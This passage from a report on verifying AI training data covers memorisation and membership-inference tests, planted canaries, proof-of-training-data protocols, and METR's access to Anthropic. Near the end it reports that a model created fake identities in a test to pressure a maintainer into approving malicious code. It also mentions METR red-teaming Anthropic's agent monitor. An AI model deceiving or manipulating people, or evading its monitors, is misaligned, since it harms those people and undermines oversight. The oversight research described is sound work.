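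For governments that want to check AI developers, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates attestation on AI chips as still needing research and development. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that does not depend on the developer's processors. It would tap the network cables of an AI data centre and record all the traffic for later checking. Even if a developer left an access out of its own log, the data would still have to pass the device on the way in or out. So far, the device exists only as a schematic design.

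## What experiments can show about a trained model's data

Attestation and tamper-evident logs work only if the company sets them up before it trains anything. Suppose Millbrook suspects, two years after sending its X-rays, that the company trained a second product on them. Millbrook may have only that product to examine. It might obtain the model file, or it might only be able to send the model questions and read the answers.

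### When a model repeats its training data

A model has *memorised* part of its training data if someone can recover information about that part from the finished model. The most direct way to recover it is *extraction*, which means getting the model to reproduce the data.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, tested whether a model had memorized hospital records from Yale. They further trained Llama 3, a general language model from Meta, on 10,000 inpatient records so that it would suggest diagnoses, and deliberately left names and dates in the records. Then they gave the model the opening of a record and compared its continuation with the real one.

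Across 10,000 responses, the model reproduced 3,192 identifying details: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names (including doctors' names) and 79 locations. When it was prompted with the first 500 tokens of a record, 28% of its responses contained a run of at least 30 tokens copied from that record. The figure was 7% before the model was trained on the records, so some of the overlap was probably standard hospital wording. Memorisation rose early in training, while the diagnoses were still getting more accurate, so a developer can't avoid it simply by stopping training before the model gets worse.

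In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered near-verbatim text of copyrighted books from four commercial general models as well, two of which produced it in response to a plain request.

Extracting a long, unusual passage from a model is good evidence that the model was trained on it, because a model that had never seen the passage would hardly ever produce it by chance. This is why the New York Times put such examples in its complaint against OpenAI. A failed extraction shows very little, because a model can learn from a record without being able to reproduce it.

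Tests of models trained on medical records are harder to interpret because much of medicine is predictable. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, tested a model trained on MIMIC-IV, a public set of de-identified records from a hospital in Boston. Given part of one patient's history, the model often predicted HIV. But the history included a very low count of a type of immune cell, so a doctor might have suspected HIV too. The model also correctly predicted hepatitis C and alcohol abuse in two other patients. When the team changed the age in those patients' prompts, the model made similar predictions for people of similar ages, which suggests that it had learned a general pattern and not the individual's record.

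### Guessing whether a record was in the training data

*Membership inference* has a narrower aim than extraction. The tester already has the record and only wants to know whether the developer trained the model on it. Most tests rely on the fact that models tend to predict their training examples slightly better than new ones. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) showed that this could work on models trained through Google's and Amazon's commercial services, and one of its datasets contained hospital discharge records. Those models were small and sorted records into categories, and later tests on language models have been much less successful.

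Nemecek, Yun and colleagues (2025) tested Llemr, a model that answers questions about patients' records, in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*. They took 10,000 question-and-answer pairs from its training data and 10,000 that its developers had held back from training. For each pair, they measured how well the model predicted the answer, then flagged the best-predicted pairs as probable training data.

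Any such test needs a cut-off, and two numbers describe the result. The *true positive rate* is the share of real training examples that the test flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of other examples that it flags by mistake. Nemecek and colleagues set the cut-off to give a false positive rate of 1%, and the true positive rate was 1.46%:

| | Number tested | Flagged as training data |
|---|---|---|
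| In the training data | 10,000 | 146 |
| Not in the training data | 10,000 | 100 |

Of the 246 records flagged, 100 would not be training examples. The share of wrong flags would be higher if most records were not training examples. With 500 training examples among 10,000 other records, the test would flag about 7 correctly and 100 wrongly.

This is why a low false positive rate matters to an accuser. A flag from this test is only 1.46 times as likely if the company used the record as if it didn't, and no court should give that result much weight. With a test that caught the same 1.46% of training examples but wrongly flagged only 0.01% of other records, a flag would be 146 times as likely if the company used the record. That would be serious evidence, even though the test would still miss nearly all training examples.

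Part of the problem could be that this test was simple. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried one of the most powerful methods available, which involves training many *reference models* on random selections of the data to learn how a model behaves when it has or hasn't been trained on each example. They trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

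Researchers summarised the test results with a measure called AUC, the chance that a test scores a randomly chosen training example higher than a randomly chosen other example. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The AUC for Llemr was 0.54. With the usual kind of training for large models, which uses each text once, Hayes and colleagues never reached 0.7. Of the 1,000 examples that their method most confidently identified as one model's training data, 287 had not been used to train it.

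The AUC reached 0.80 when a model trained on the same data ten times. Developers often make several passes over a small clinical dataset, so clinical models may be easier to test than general ones. However, a hospital could not normally use this method on a commercial model, because the hospital would need to know how the company trained the model and pay to train dozens of similar ones.

### Why a membership test can't prove an accusation

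*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that outsiders could not measure the false positive rate of even a better test. They would need to know how often the test would flag the record if the company had not used it, which requires models trained in the same way without the record. Outsiders do not have these models. Nemecek and colleagues could calculate their rates only because Llemr's developers had published which examples they used.

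Accusers have tried substitutes. One is to run the test on newer texts that cannot have been in the training data. But newer texts discuss newer events, which alone may make them harder for a model to predict. Another is to compare a published text with versions that the author never released. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text changes the rest of the internet. A model that was not trained on the Harry Potter books would still assign the name "Harry Potter" a higher probability than an alternative the author might have chosen, because so many other pages mention him.

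Membership inference tests also often flag records that only resemble a real training example, as Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*. They imagined an auditor presenting such a test in court, and the accused company discrediting it by showing how it performs on similar records. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that models memorise by combining similar passages, and that a near-copy can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. Hospital notes contain many near-copies, so a flag on one of Millbrook's records might be due to a similar record that another hospital had lawfully shared.

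Zhang and colleagues' argument is convincing for published texts, but a hospital can run a better test than a newspaper because its records are private. Suppose Millbrook had picked 10,000 patients at random and never sent their X-rays. If the company had not trained the suspect model on the X-rays it received, the test should flag both groups at about the same rate. If it had, a test as weak as the one on Llemr would be expected to flag about 100 X-rays in the withheld group and 146 among 10,000 of those sent. If the flags are independent, a gap that large would happen by chance only about once in 2,000 tests. This would be good evidence that the company had used the batch, though it would not show which patients' X-rays it had used. Millbrook would have to hold back the random group before sending anything.

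### Planted marker records

Zhang and colleagues recommend a more deliberate version of this, in which the data's owner plants random markers, often called *canaries*. Millbrook could choose one code at random from 1,000 and put it in the data it sends. Later it would measure the probability that the suspect model assigns to each of the 1,000 codes. If the model has never seen the data, the real code is no more likely than any other to rank first, so the chance of a false accusation is 1 in 1,000. In general, if there are *N* possible codes and Millbrook counts a rank in the top *k* as a match, the false positive rate is at most *k/N*. Millbrook doesn't need to know anything about the rest of the training data.

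The calculation holds only if Millbrook chose the code at random and the code reached the model through the data in question. Millbrook would also be wise to keep the code secret, since a company that knew about it could delete it.

Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, tried markers on electronic health records (EHRs). They added a random label, A or B, to the end of the record of each of 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients, and trained a model to predict medical events. Then they checked, for each patient, whether the model favoured the label that patient had been given.

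The AUC was 0.549 for patients in the training data and 0.500 for patients held back. To check the method, the team also trained a model on only 1,000 patients until it had nearly memorized their records, and it recovered the labels perfectly.

For an individual patient, 0.549 is little better than guessing. But with so many patients, the uncertainty was only about 0.002 either way, so the result could hardly be chance. A hospital that labelled all its records like this might be able to prove that a company had used the dataset, even though no patient could prove that the company had used their own record. The labels would not add any false medical information to the records.

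The labelled records made up all of the training data, and the signal might be too weak to find if they were a small part of a much larger collection. The model was also small, with 49.5 million parameters. A company could remove an unexplained field while cleaning the data, perhaps innocently. The tester also needs to see the probabilities the model assigns to each label, which many commercial services do not show.

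### Checking a model before it leaves a secure environment

Unlike Millbrook, the staff of a secure data environment know exactly what the researchers trained the model on. They want to know whether releasing the model would expose anyone's private information.

*Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments* (2021) called for new policies and tools because ordinary output checks do not suit trained models. This is probably the reason for the restrictions at OpenSAFELY and UK LLC. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) notes that the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, recognises the disclosure risk but offers general advice rather than practical tools.

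Researchers have since written their own tools, including SACRO-ML, which is described in *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022). It runs simulated attacks on a finished model and reports how much they reveal. It can also check a model's settings before training, so that researchers don't spend time on a model that staff will refuse to release. The later work on tree-based models uses similar checks, which take little computation, to decide which models need the full attacks.

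Some risks from trained models resemble those from an ordinary table. A decision tree sorts patients into groups using a series of questions. If one group contains a single patient, the tree may reveal that patient's diagnosis, just as a count of one in a table might.

Membership inference is much more useful here than in supporting an accusation, because the staff can hold some records out of training and measure the false positive rate directly. Zhang and colleagues accept this use. But a model that passes has only resisted the attacks the staff tried, and a good average can hide a few exposed people. Tonekaboni and colleagues therefore tested a model on patients with a diagnosis or procedure code that appeared only once in the training data. Two codes led the model to predict a sensitive condition with high probability, though both strongly implied the condition anyway.

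NHS England could run tests like these on Foresight without releasing it. The tests would measure the risk to patients, but would not help to decide whether the training counted as Covid research.

### When the developer cooperates

A company that wants to prove what it trained a model on can do much more than submit the model for testing. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, called this *proof of training data*. For the AI company that received Millbrook's X-rays, it would work as follows:

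1. The company hashes every training file and combines the hashes into one number, the *seed*. The seed determines the model's random starting values and the order in which it will see the files. Changing a single file would change both.
2. The company trains the model and saves a copy, called a *checkpoint*, at regular intervals.
3. It gives the verifier the files, the code and all the checkpoints.
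4. The verifier calculates the seed again and checks the starting values and the order.
5. The verifier tests each checkpoint on a sample of the files. A model remembers best what it has just seen, so each checkpoint should do unusually well on the files that came immediately before it.
6. The verifier looks for sudden jumps between checkpoints, then repeats the training for any suspicious stretches and some random ones. The result should closely match the company's next checkpoint.

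The team tried to cheat the protocol using GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The protocol caught a false history made by joining two training runs, another with invented checkpoints in between, and runs that skipped some of the declared data. Checking 1% of the data took about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting the stretches of training that the verifier had to repeat.

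The protocol was worse at detecting extra data, which is what Millbrook would worry about. The memory test can't help, because the verifier doesn't know which files to test. When the team secretly added 5% of a different kind of data to one stretch of training, the jump between checkpoints revealed it. But Choi and colleagues say that a modest amount of data, added in a few places, would go undetected. Millbrook's X-rays could easily be a modest amount in a large company's training run.

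Later work has tried to close this gap by recording every training step. *Training Witnesses* describes a system that takes a fingerprint of the model and of the data at each step, signs the fingerprints into a chain, and occasionally repeats a step. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it slowed training by at most 19% and used at most 11% more memory at the largest size. The practical version relies on a disguised program that runs on the company's own computers, and it assumes that the company cannot copy or alter that program, which is more worrying than having to trust a chip manufacturer.

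*SciCheck* (2026) describes a similar spot-check scheme, tested only on models with up to 500,000 parameters. The paper acknowledges that a developer who learns during training which steps the verifier has picked can cheat freely after the last of them. *ReplayAudit* (2026), designed for companies that pay someone else to adapt a model, avoids this by choosing the steps at random after the developer has sealed its records. *SciCheck* also found that a developer could submit records from one training run with the model from another, unless the verifier checks that the records form an unbroken chain ending in the submitted model. The paper predicts that its scheme would catch unauthorised data, but did not test this directly.

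Zero-knowledge proofs are also getting faster. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports producing a proof in under a minute and checking it in less than half a second, for models much larger than earlier systems could handle. But those timings used invented numbers as inputs, so they don't yet show how long the proofs would take for a real training run.

Without such proofs, the verifier has to see the data, which is awkward if the company's training files include records of other hospitals' patients. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests giving the verifier only hashes and running the checks on computers that both sides trust, with no outside connection and no permanent storage. A secure data environment would be a natural place to run these checks.

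None of these protocols covers a second model that the company keeps to itself.

### Has the company deleted what the model learned?

Deleting Millbrook's X-rays does not remove what a model learned from them. The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without them, which can be very expensive. *Unlearning* methods adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on the data.

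Researchers usually test unlearning by comparing the adjusted model with one retrained from scratch without the data. They also try membership inference and extraction on the records the model should have forgotten. Outsiders rarely have a retrained model to compare against, and the other tests are too weak to confirm deletion. With the 1% cut-off used on Llemr, more than 98% of the real training examples went unflagged, so a company that had deleted nothing would pass that test for almost every record.

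A model that passes one kind of test may fail another. When Hayes and colleagues tested a method for guessing which examples a model was trained on, 713 of its 1,000 most confident guesses were correct. But they could not realistically extract any of those 713 examples, and estimated that even the easiest would take about 230,000 attempts. A company also can't assume that further training will erase old data. Li and colleagues found that up to 87% of the passages one medical model had memorised survived training on a new task.

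Markers can show that a removal failed. If Millbrook's code still ranks first after the company claims to have removed the X-rays, the claim is almost certainly false. But the model may have lost the code and still retain other information from the X-rays, even if the code no longer stands out.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, avoids these difficulties by ordering companies to delete the whole model. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete face recognition models built with users' photos. It reached similar settlements in 2022 with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data, and in 2023 with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition in its shops.

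The Everalbum order required the company to give a written assurance, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had carried out the deletion. FTC orders normally also let the agency demand records and interview staff, so it could have checked the deletion itself. There seems to be no published account of FTC staff inspecting a company's systems to confirm that a model had been deleted.

If the company trained a replacement, a proof of training data could show that the new model had not used the forbidden files, but not whether anyone had kept a copy of the old model.

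## What outside reviewers of frontier AI developers have been able to check

A user of a frontier AI developer's products can end up in Millbrook's position, suspecting that private material helped train a model but having little to examine except the result. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, was in this position in September 2026. He and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had spent most of a year on the equations of fluid motion. They used several AI tools, and Buckmaster says they put all their drafts into one of them, OpenAI's coding tool Codex. On 15 August they proved that a fluid without friction can reach infinite speed under a smooth outside force. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that the same can happen in the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction. The proof, which an internal OpenAI model produced in 88 hours, settled a famous problem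 with a $1 million prize.

Buckmaster found the timing troubling because he knew of almost nobody else using an outside force. He asked OpenAI whether its model could see the pair's Codex sessions or had learned from them in training. By his account in Scientific American, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said the model had not looked up user data, but he would not answer the question about training. Buckmaster says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used the drafts, and he has not accused it of doing so.

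According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company started work on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. It gave its AI agents every version of the Navier–Stokes problem, with and without an outside force. It says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair released it, and that the proofs differ significantly. That is fair evidence against copying, though a model could learn that an approach works without reproducing anyone's proof.

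In its own post, OpenAI called an influence through training unlikely but said it "cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine quotes a firmer statement from OpenAI, that Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training. Both could be true, because the first statement covers both men's use of all OpenAI's products at any time, while the second covers only Buckmaster's use of Codex in those two months. The August breakthrough falls within that period, so the firmer statement, if true, resolves the most serious suspicion.

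### What would settle the Codex question

An inspector could check the claim that nobody looked at the drafts against the access log for the pair's accounts. The claim about training depends mostly on dates. OpenAI had been training the new model since 28 August, and it switched its agents to a further trained version during the work. The August drafts could not have got in if OpenAI had finished collecting all the user data used at any stage of the model before July. To check this, the inspector would need OpenAI's list of the datasets in each training run and the date it closed each one, if such a list exists.

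Searching the training files, as the news publishers' experts did, would also help. The drafts were private and full of unusual formulas, so finding one would be close to proof. Not finding one would prove less, because "data derived from their usage" might be a rewritten problem or a rating of an answer that contains none of Buckmaster's sentences. Testing the finished model would provide even weaker evidence, because neither man is known to have planted a marker and the model was not public when the dispute began.

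The best mechanism would therefore be a dated, fingerprinted list of training data that OpenAI had deposited with a third party before the dispute began, and a reviewer with enough access to check that the list was complete. There seems to be no published account of an outsider checking any of this. The usual privacy objection would be easy to meet, since Buckmaster and Alpöge could consent to a search for their own drafts.

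### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR, a California nonprofit that tests frontier models, probably has more experience examining these companies from the inside than any other outside reviewer. It has reviewed Anthropic several times. Its published reviews assess how capable and dangerous the models are, and do not appear to cover whose data went into them. They still show what a developer will let an outsider see and then disclose.

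Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that two of its models posed very little risk of sabotage, which METR assessed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR said the pilot's methods would not yet hold up against a developer who tried to game the review.

In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including tests of the model, which are a clear case of verification because METR ran them itself.

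Access varied a good deal between reviews. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but redacted nothing. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting "employee-like access".

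The largest review is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company (12 August to 29 October) with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. Its reviewers interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and staff use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

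Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence was an index combining many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

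Readers cannot examine the rest of the evidence in the same way. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence its team had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety work and making models more capable.

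METR's access was most useful where Anthropic's public and private statements differed. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Brinsa reports, its central estimate was just under two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could see the difference between the public and private statements because it had both versions. Nobody made the equivalent comparison for the NHS Federated Data Platform, where the public paperwork and the list of account holders did not match.

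For the public, METR's findings are still assurance, because Anthropic chose the reviewer and supplied most of the evidence. The assurance is strong, however. METR kept control of its conclusions and took no payment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that a team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions might lead to it losing access in future, a pressure that a regulator with legal powers would not face.

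METR has also done more hands-on work. According to METR's *Updates*, one staff member spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In a similar exercise at OpenAI, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also found weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. DeepMind's review panel similarly did not verify whether the problems First Base found had been fixed.

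This kind of access need not be limited to Anthropic. In the same month, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

### Tests in which neither side sees the other's secrets

METR's staff have to see confidential material to judge it. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has tried to avoid this through remote analysis, the approach OpenSAFELY takes with GP records. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two of OpenMined's projects.

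The first was for the Christchurch Call, an international effort against extremist content online. Outside researchers studied the recommendation systems of LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion. They wrote their code using invented data, and each company approved requests before running them on its real data. Unlike at OpenSAFELY, the companies being studied decided which questions to answer.

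The second trial, with the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute) and Anthropic, used secure hardware. The institute has test questions about dangerous biology that it doesn't want to give to developers, and developers don't want to hand over their models. A sealed area of the hardware ran the test and returned a score. The team used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and public biology questions in place of the secret ones. The trial showed that the method could work but produced no findings about a frontier model. Google's later test with outside evaluators went further by using one of the company's own Gemini models.

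Both methods suit questions that a reviewer can write as code beforehand. Interviews suit the rest, such as why a team chose a particular dataset. METR learned a good deal from its 15 or so interviews.

### Promises about health chats

Frontier developers now also receive medical records directly from patients. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate area of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and fitness apps. It promised to store conversations there apart from others and not to use them to train its foundation models. Anthropic made a similar promise about training when it let users connect health records to Claude that month.

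HIPAA gives users little protection here because it generally doesn't cover records that people give to a consumer app themselves. No hospital has signed a contract with OpenAI on their behalf, so none has a right to audit the company.

A researcher with a test account can watch what OpenAI's website sends from the browser and see whether it passes details to advertisers. The company that fetches the medical records for OpenAI has a record of what it delivered. But only OpenAI's systems show whether a health conversation later reached a training set, or which employees opened it. A user could put a distinctive phrase in a chat and check whether a later model repeats it, but a single phrase would probably leave no trace.

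The FTC can demand documents if it suspects a company has broken its privacy promises. Washington State's My Health My Data Act covers consumer health data outside HIPAA and lets individuals sue. In Europe, data protection authorities can order access to personal data and to a company's premises and equipment. These powers are strong, but they all depend on somebody first suspecting a breach, and a patient would not notice if their chat ended up in a training run.

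### Proposals for auditors, and what the law allows

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four grades of outside audit, called AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check continuously, using methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The grades would let readers judge how far to trust a clean report, which they can't do with NHS England's audit reports because those list only the faults.

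Jonas Schuett's *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023) argues for a team inside each company that reports to the board and checks whether the company's risk controls work. Such a team could see almost everything, and the company would have to reveal little to outsiders, but the public would get only the team's assurance. Still, an internal auditor might well have caught a mistake like the one in NHS England's DPIA.

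*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) comes closest to Millbrook's concerns. It recommends using markers that would let data owners detect unauthorised use, requiring developers and data vendors to report datasets, improving dataset security, and having vendors check who their customers are. Reporting would work best if the regulator could also see the datasets, since a list doesn't show whether any have been left out.

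Anthropic says it signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies voluntarily pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. It holds that evaluators should have expertise and own no shares in the company they evaluate. Under a voluntary pledge, the company can still choose the evaluator and set the terms.

The law gives regulators more in Europe than in the US states:

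| Law | What it lets a regulator see | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Since August 2026 the European Commission can demand documents, test a general-purpose model, ask for its source code and appoint independent experts. It can fine a company that refuses or gives false information | The power to test concerns the model, so training records have to come through requests for information |
| EU GDPR | Data protection authorities can inspect personal data, premises and equipment | Covers personal data only |
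| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and send the state summaries of some risk assessments. The law also protects whistleblowers | No general right to inspect a developer's systems |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | Developers must publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | Relies mainly on what developers report |

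The EU also requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, and the official template requires them to say whether they used data from users. California's AB 2013 requires a summary of training datasets. In these documents, OpenAI would have to say publicly whether it uses user data in general, but they are not detailed enough to show whether one mathematician's drafts were used to train a particular model. Someone would also have to check the developer's statements.

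### Carrying the health mechanisms over

Frontier developers could adopt each of the mechanisms that health services use, though some would change a good deal on the way.

| Mechanism | What the developer would have to build | Who would hold the record |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection rights | An inventory of datasets, training runs and models, and staff who can answer questions about it | The developer, with the inspector keeping copies of what it relied on |
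| Controller-held logs | A live feed of every staff access to a customer's data and every transfer of it into training | The customer, or a trustee acting for consumers |
| Output-checked environment | A platform where reviewers can run code on logs, datasets and models | An operator independent of both sides |
| Public job log | A register of training runs, with dates, purposes and types of data | A public body or archive |
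| Tamper-evident log | Fingerprints of dataset lists and access records, combined into one published value | The developer keeps the entries; regulators, customers and rival companies keep the published values |
| Attestation | Training and chat software that runs only on approved hardware and logs each use of data | The verifier receives the signed reports, and ideally someone else owns the machines |

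Inspection rights are the easiest to copy, because business customers in Europe already have them under Article 28 of the GDPR when the developer acts as their processor. But large technology suppliers usually prefer to send a certificate from an auditor they have hired. NHS England's right to publish is the part of its audits worth copying. An audited university can confirm that a report is accurate but cannot remove findings, whereas Anthropic could redact METR's evidence. Inspectors should also ask for an inventory of models, which the published NHS audit findings never mention.

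Google Cloud's Access Transparency service gives customers logs of when Google's staff have accessed their content. An AI developer could extend the idea to training, so that a hospital using its model would see an entry if any of the hospital's data entered a training set. Google writes the log, so it is weaker evidence than a hospital's record of its own staff, but the customer gets its copy at the time, before anyone knows there will be a dispute.

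In health, a secure environment protects patients from the analysts. A secure environment for reviewing AI developers would have to protect the developer, letting analysts work on its logs and datasets while an output check keeps them from taking away its secrets. Anthropic's redactions were in effect an output check run by the organisation under review. OpenSAFELY's checkers apply published rules, and a developer and reviewer could also agree on rules before the work starts. The rules might, for example, always let the reviewer publish a rounded version of any figure its conclusion depends on. An independent checker would then apply the rules, so the developer could not decide what to hide after seeing the findings.

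A public log of training runs would show much less than OpenSAFELY's, because no developer would publish its code. Even a few fields would have helped Buckmaster, particularly the date of the newest user data in each run. It would be hard to know whether the log was complete. A reviewer could add up the computing power that the listed runs would need and compare the total with what the developer used, but this would require figures like those in the check Anthropic dropped. The comparison would reveal a large missing run but not a small one, and the second product that Millbrook feared would take a tiny fraction of a frontier developer's computing power.

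Tamper-evident logs probably offer the most for the effort they take. A developer could publish one short value for each training run and reveal nothing about its data until a court or regulator asked. It would have to fingerprint the original conversations as well as the processed ones, because removing a name changes a file's fingerprint completely, so Buckmaster's own copy of a draft would never match a de-identified version. Such a log can't show data that nobody entered in it.

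Attestation suits health chats better than frontier training. The main promise about ChatGPT Health is that its conversations will not be used for training, and Apple already runs servers whose published software is meant to keep no data after answering a request. A developer could encrypt health conversations so that only approved software could open them, and outsiders could check that this software had no route to the training files. Because ChatGPT Health keeps a history, the approved software would also have to control the storage. Attesting the training of a frontier model would be much harder, and it would still prove nothing about data the company held in readable form.

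### Who stands where the hospital stood

Most of these mechanisms depend on someone other than the company having the data first. Millbrook could list the X-rays it sent, hold some back for comparison, or refuse to let them leave. A frontier developer usually collects its data from its own users and the web, trains the model and keeps the logs itself, so no outside party is in Millbrook's position.

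Having a hospital between patients and the company makes a real difference, but a smaller one than it seems. It did not help much at the Royal Free, which sent DeepMind 1.6 million records and left the company to log access to them. NHS England was the intermediary between patients and Palantir, and it still got its own paperwork wrong. Once the data has left, a hospital depends on the company nearly as much as Buckmaster does, though it also has a contract, a copy of what it sent, and enough money and standing to complain.

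Some data reaches frontier developers through an organisation that controls it. Business customers decide how the developer may use what they upload, publishers license their archives, and Mayo Clinic will own the model it builds with Microsoft. These organisations could demand logs and marker records in their next contract, without any new law. The gap in oversight is widest for consumers' conversations and web pages, where each person has too little at stake to negotiate.

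Some checks on AI developers would need an outside party to fill the role that hospitals fill in health data governance. A cloud provider holds the machines and could keep a separate record, but it may also be an investor or partner, as Microsoft is with OpenAI. A nonprofit such as METR has the expertise but depends on being invited. A regulator can demand access, though few have staff who could follow a training pipeline. The EU's power to appoint independent experts could combine a nonprofit's expertise with a regulator's authority, giving reviewers like METR's a legal right of access that doesn't depend on how the developer received their last report. The experts would need to receive records during training, because a regulator who arrives two years later will find only what the developer kept.

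### Developers' objections

**Trade secrets** are the objection that has most limited what the public can see. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. People who fear a race between AI companies also have reasons not to want such methods published.

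The confidentiality objection justifies keeping the evidence from the public, but it doesn't settle who should decide what to remove. A judge could rule on disputed extracts in the New York Times case, whereas METR had nobody to appeal to. The objection is also weaker for claims about data than for claims about research speed, because a reviewer can report that a hospital's files were absent from every training list without disclosing what the lists contained.

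Security is a fair concern, because each reviewer gives attackers another possible way in. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its public systems, though METR believes that no sensitive information was exposed. Outside tests can also go wrong in other ways. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to Anthropic, its model Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities during a UK AI Security Institute test to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute says its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm.

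Reviewers can reduce the risk of leaks by working on the developer's premises and taking nothing away. METR (2026) describes sorting information into six levels of confidentiality and telling only the researchers directly involved about unreleased models, which they refer to by code names. A team of two or three with employee-like access adds little to the risk, because thousands of the developer's own staff already have such access.

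**User privacy** is the objection closest to the health cases, and the one developers could most easily use to refuse all outside access. A reviewer who reads people's conversations to find out whether the developer misused them intrudes on those people again. But most of the questions can be answered with very little reading. Account permissions, access logs and dataset dates contain no conversations, and reviewers can check them without learning who the users are if the developer replaces names with codes. Where a search of the text is unavoidable, a program can run it and return a count. People like Buckmaster, who want to know what happened to their own words, can also consent to a search that covers only their own conversations.
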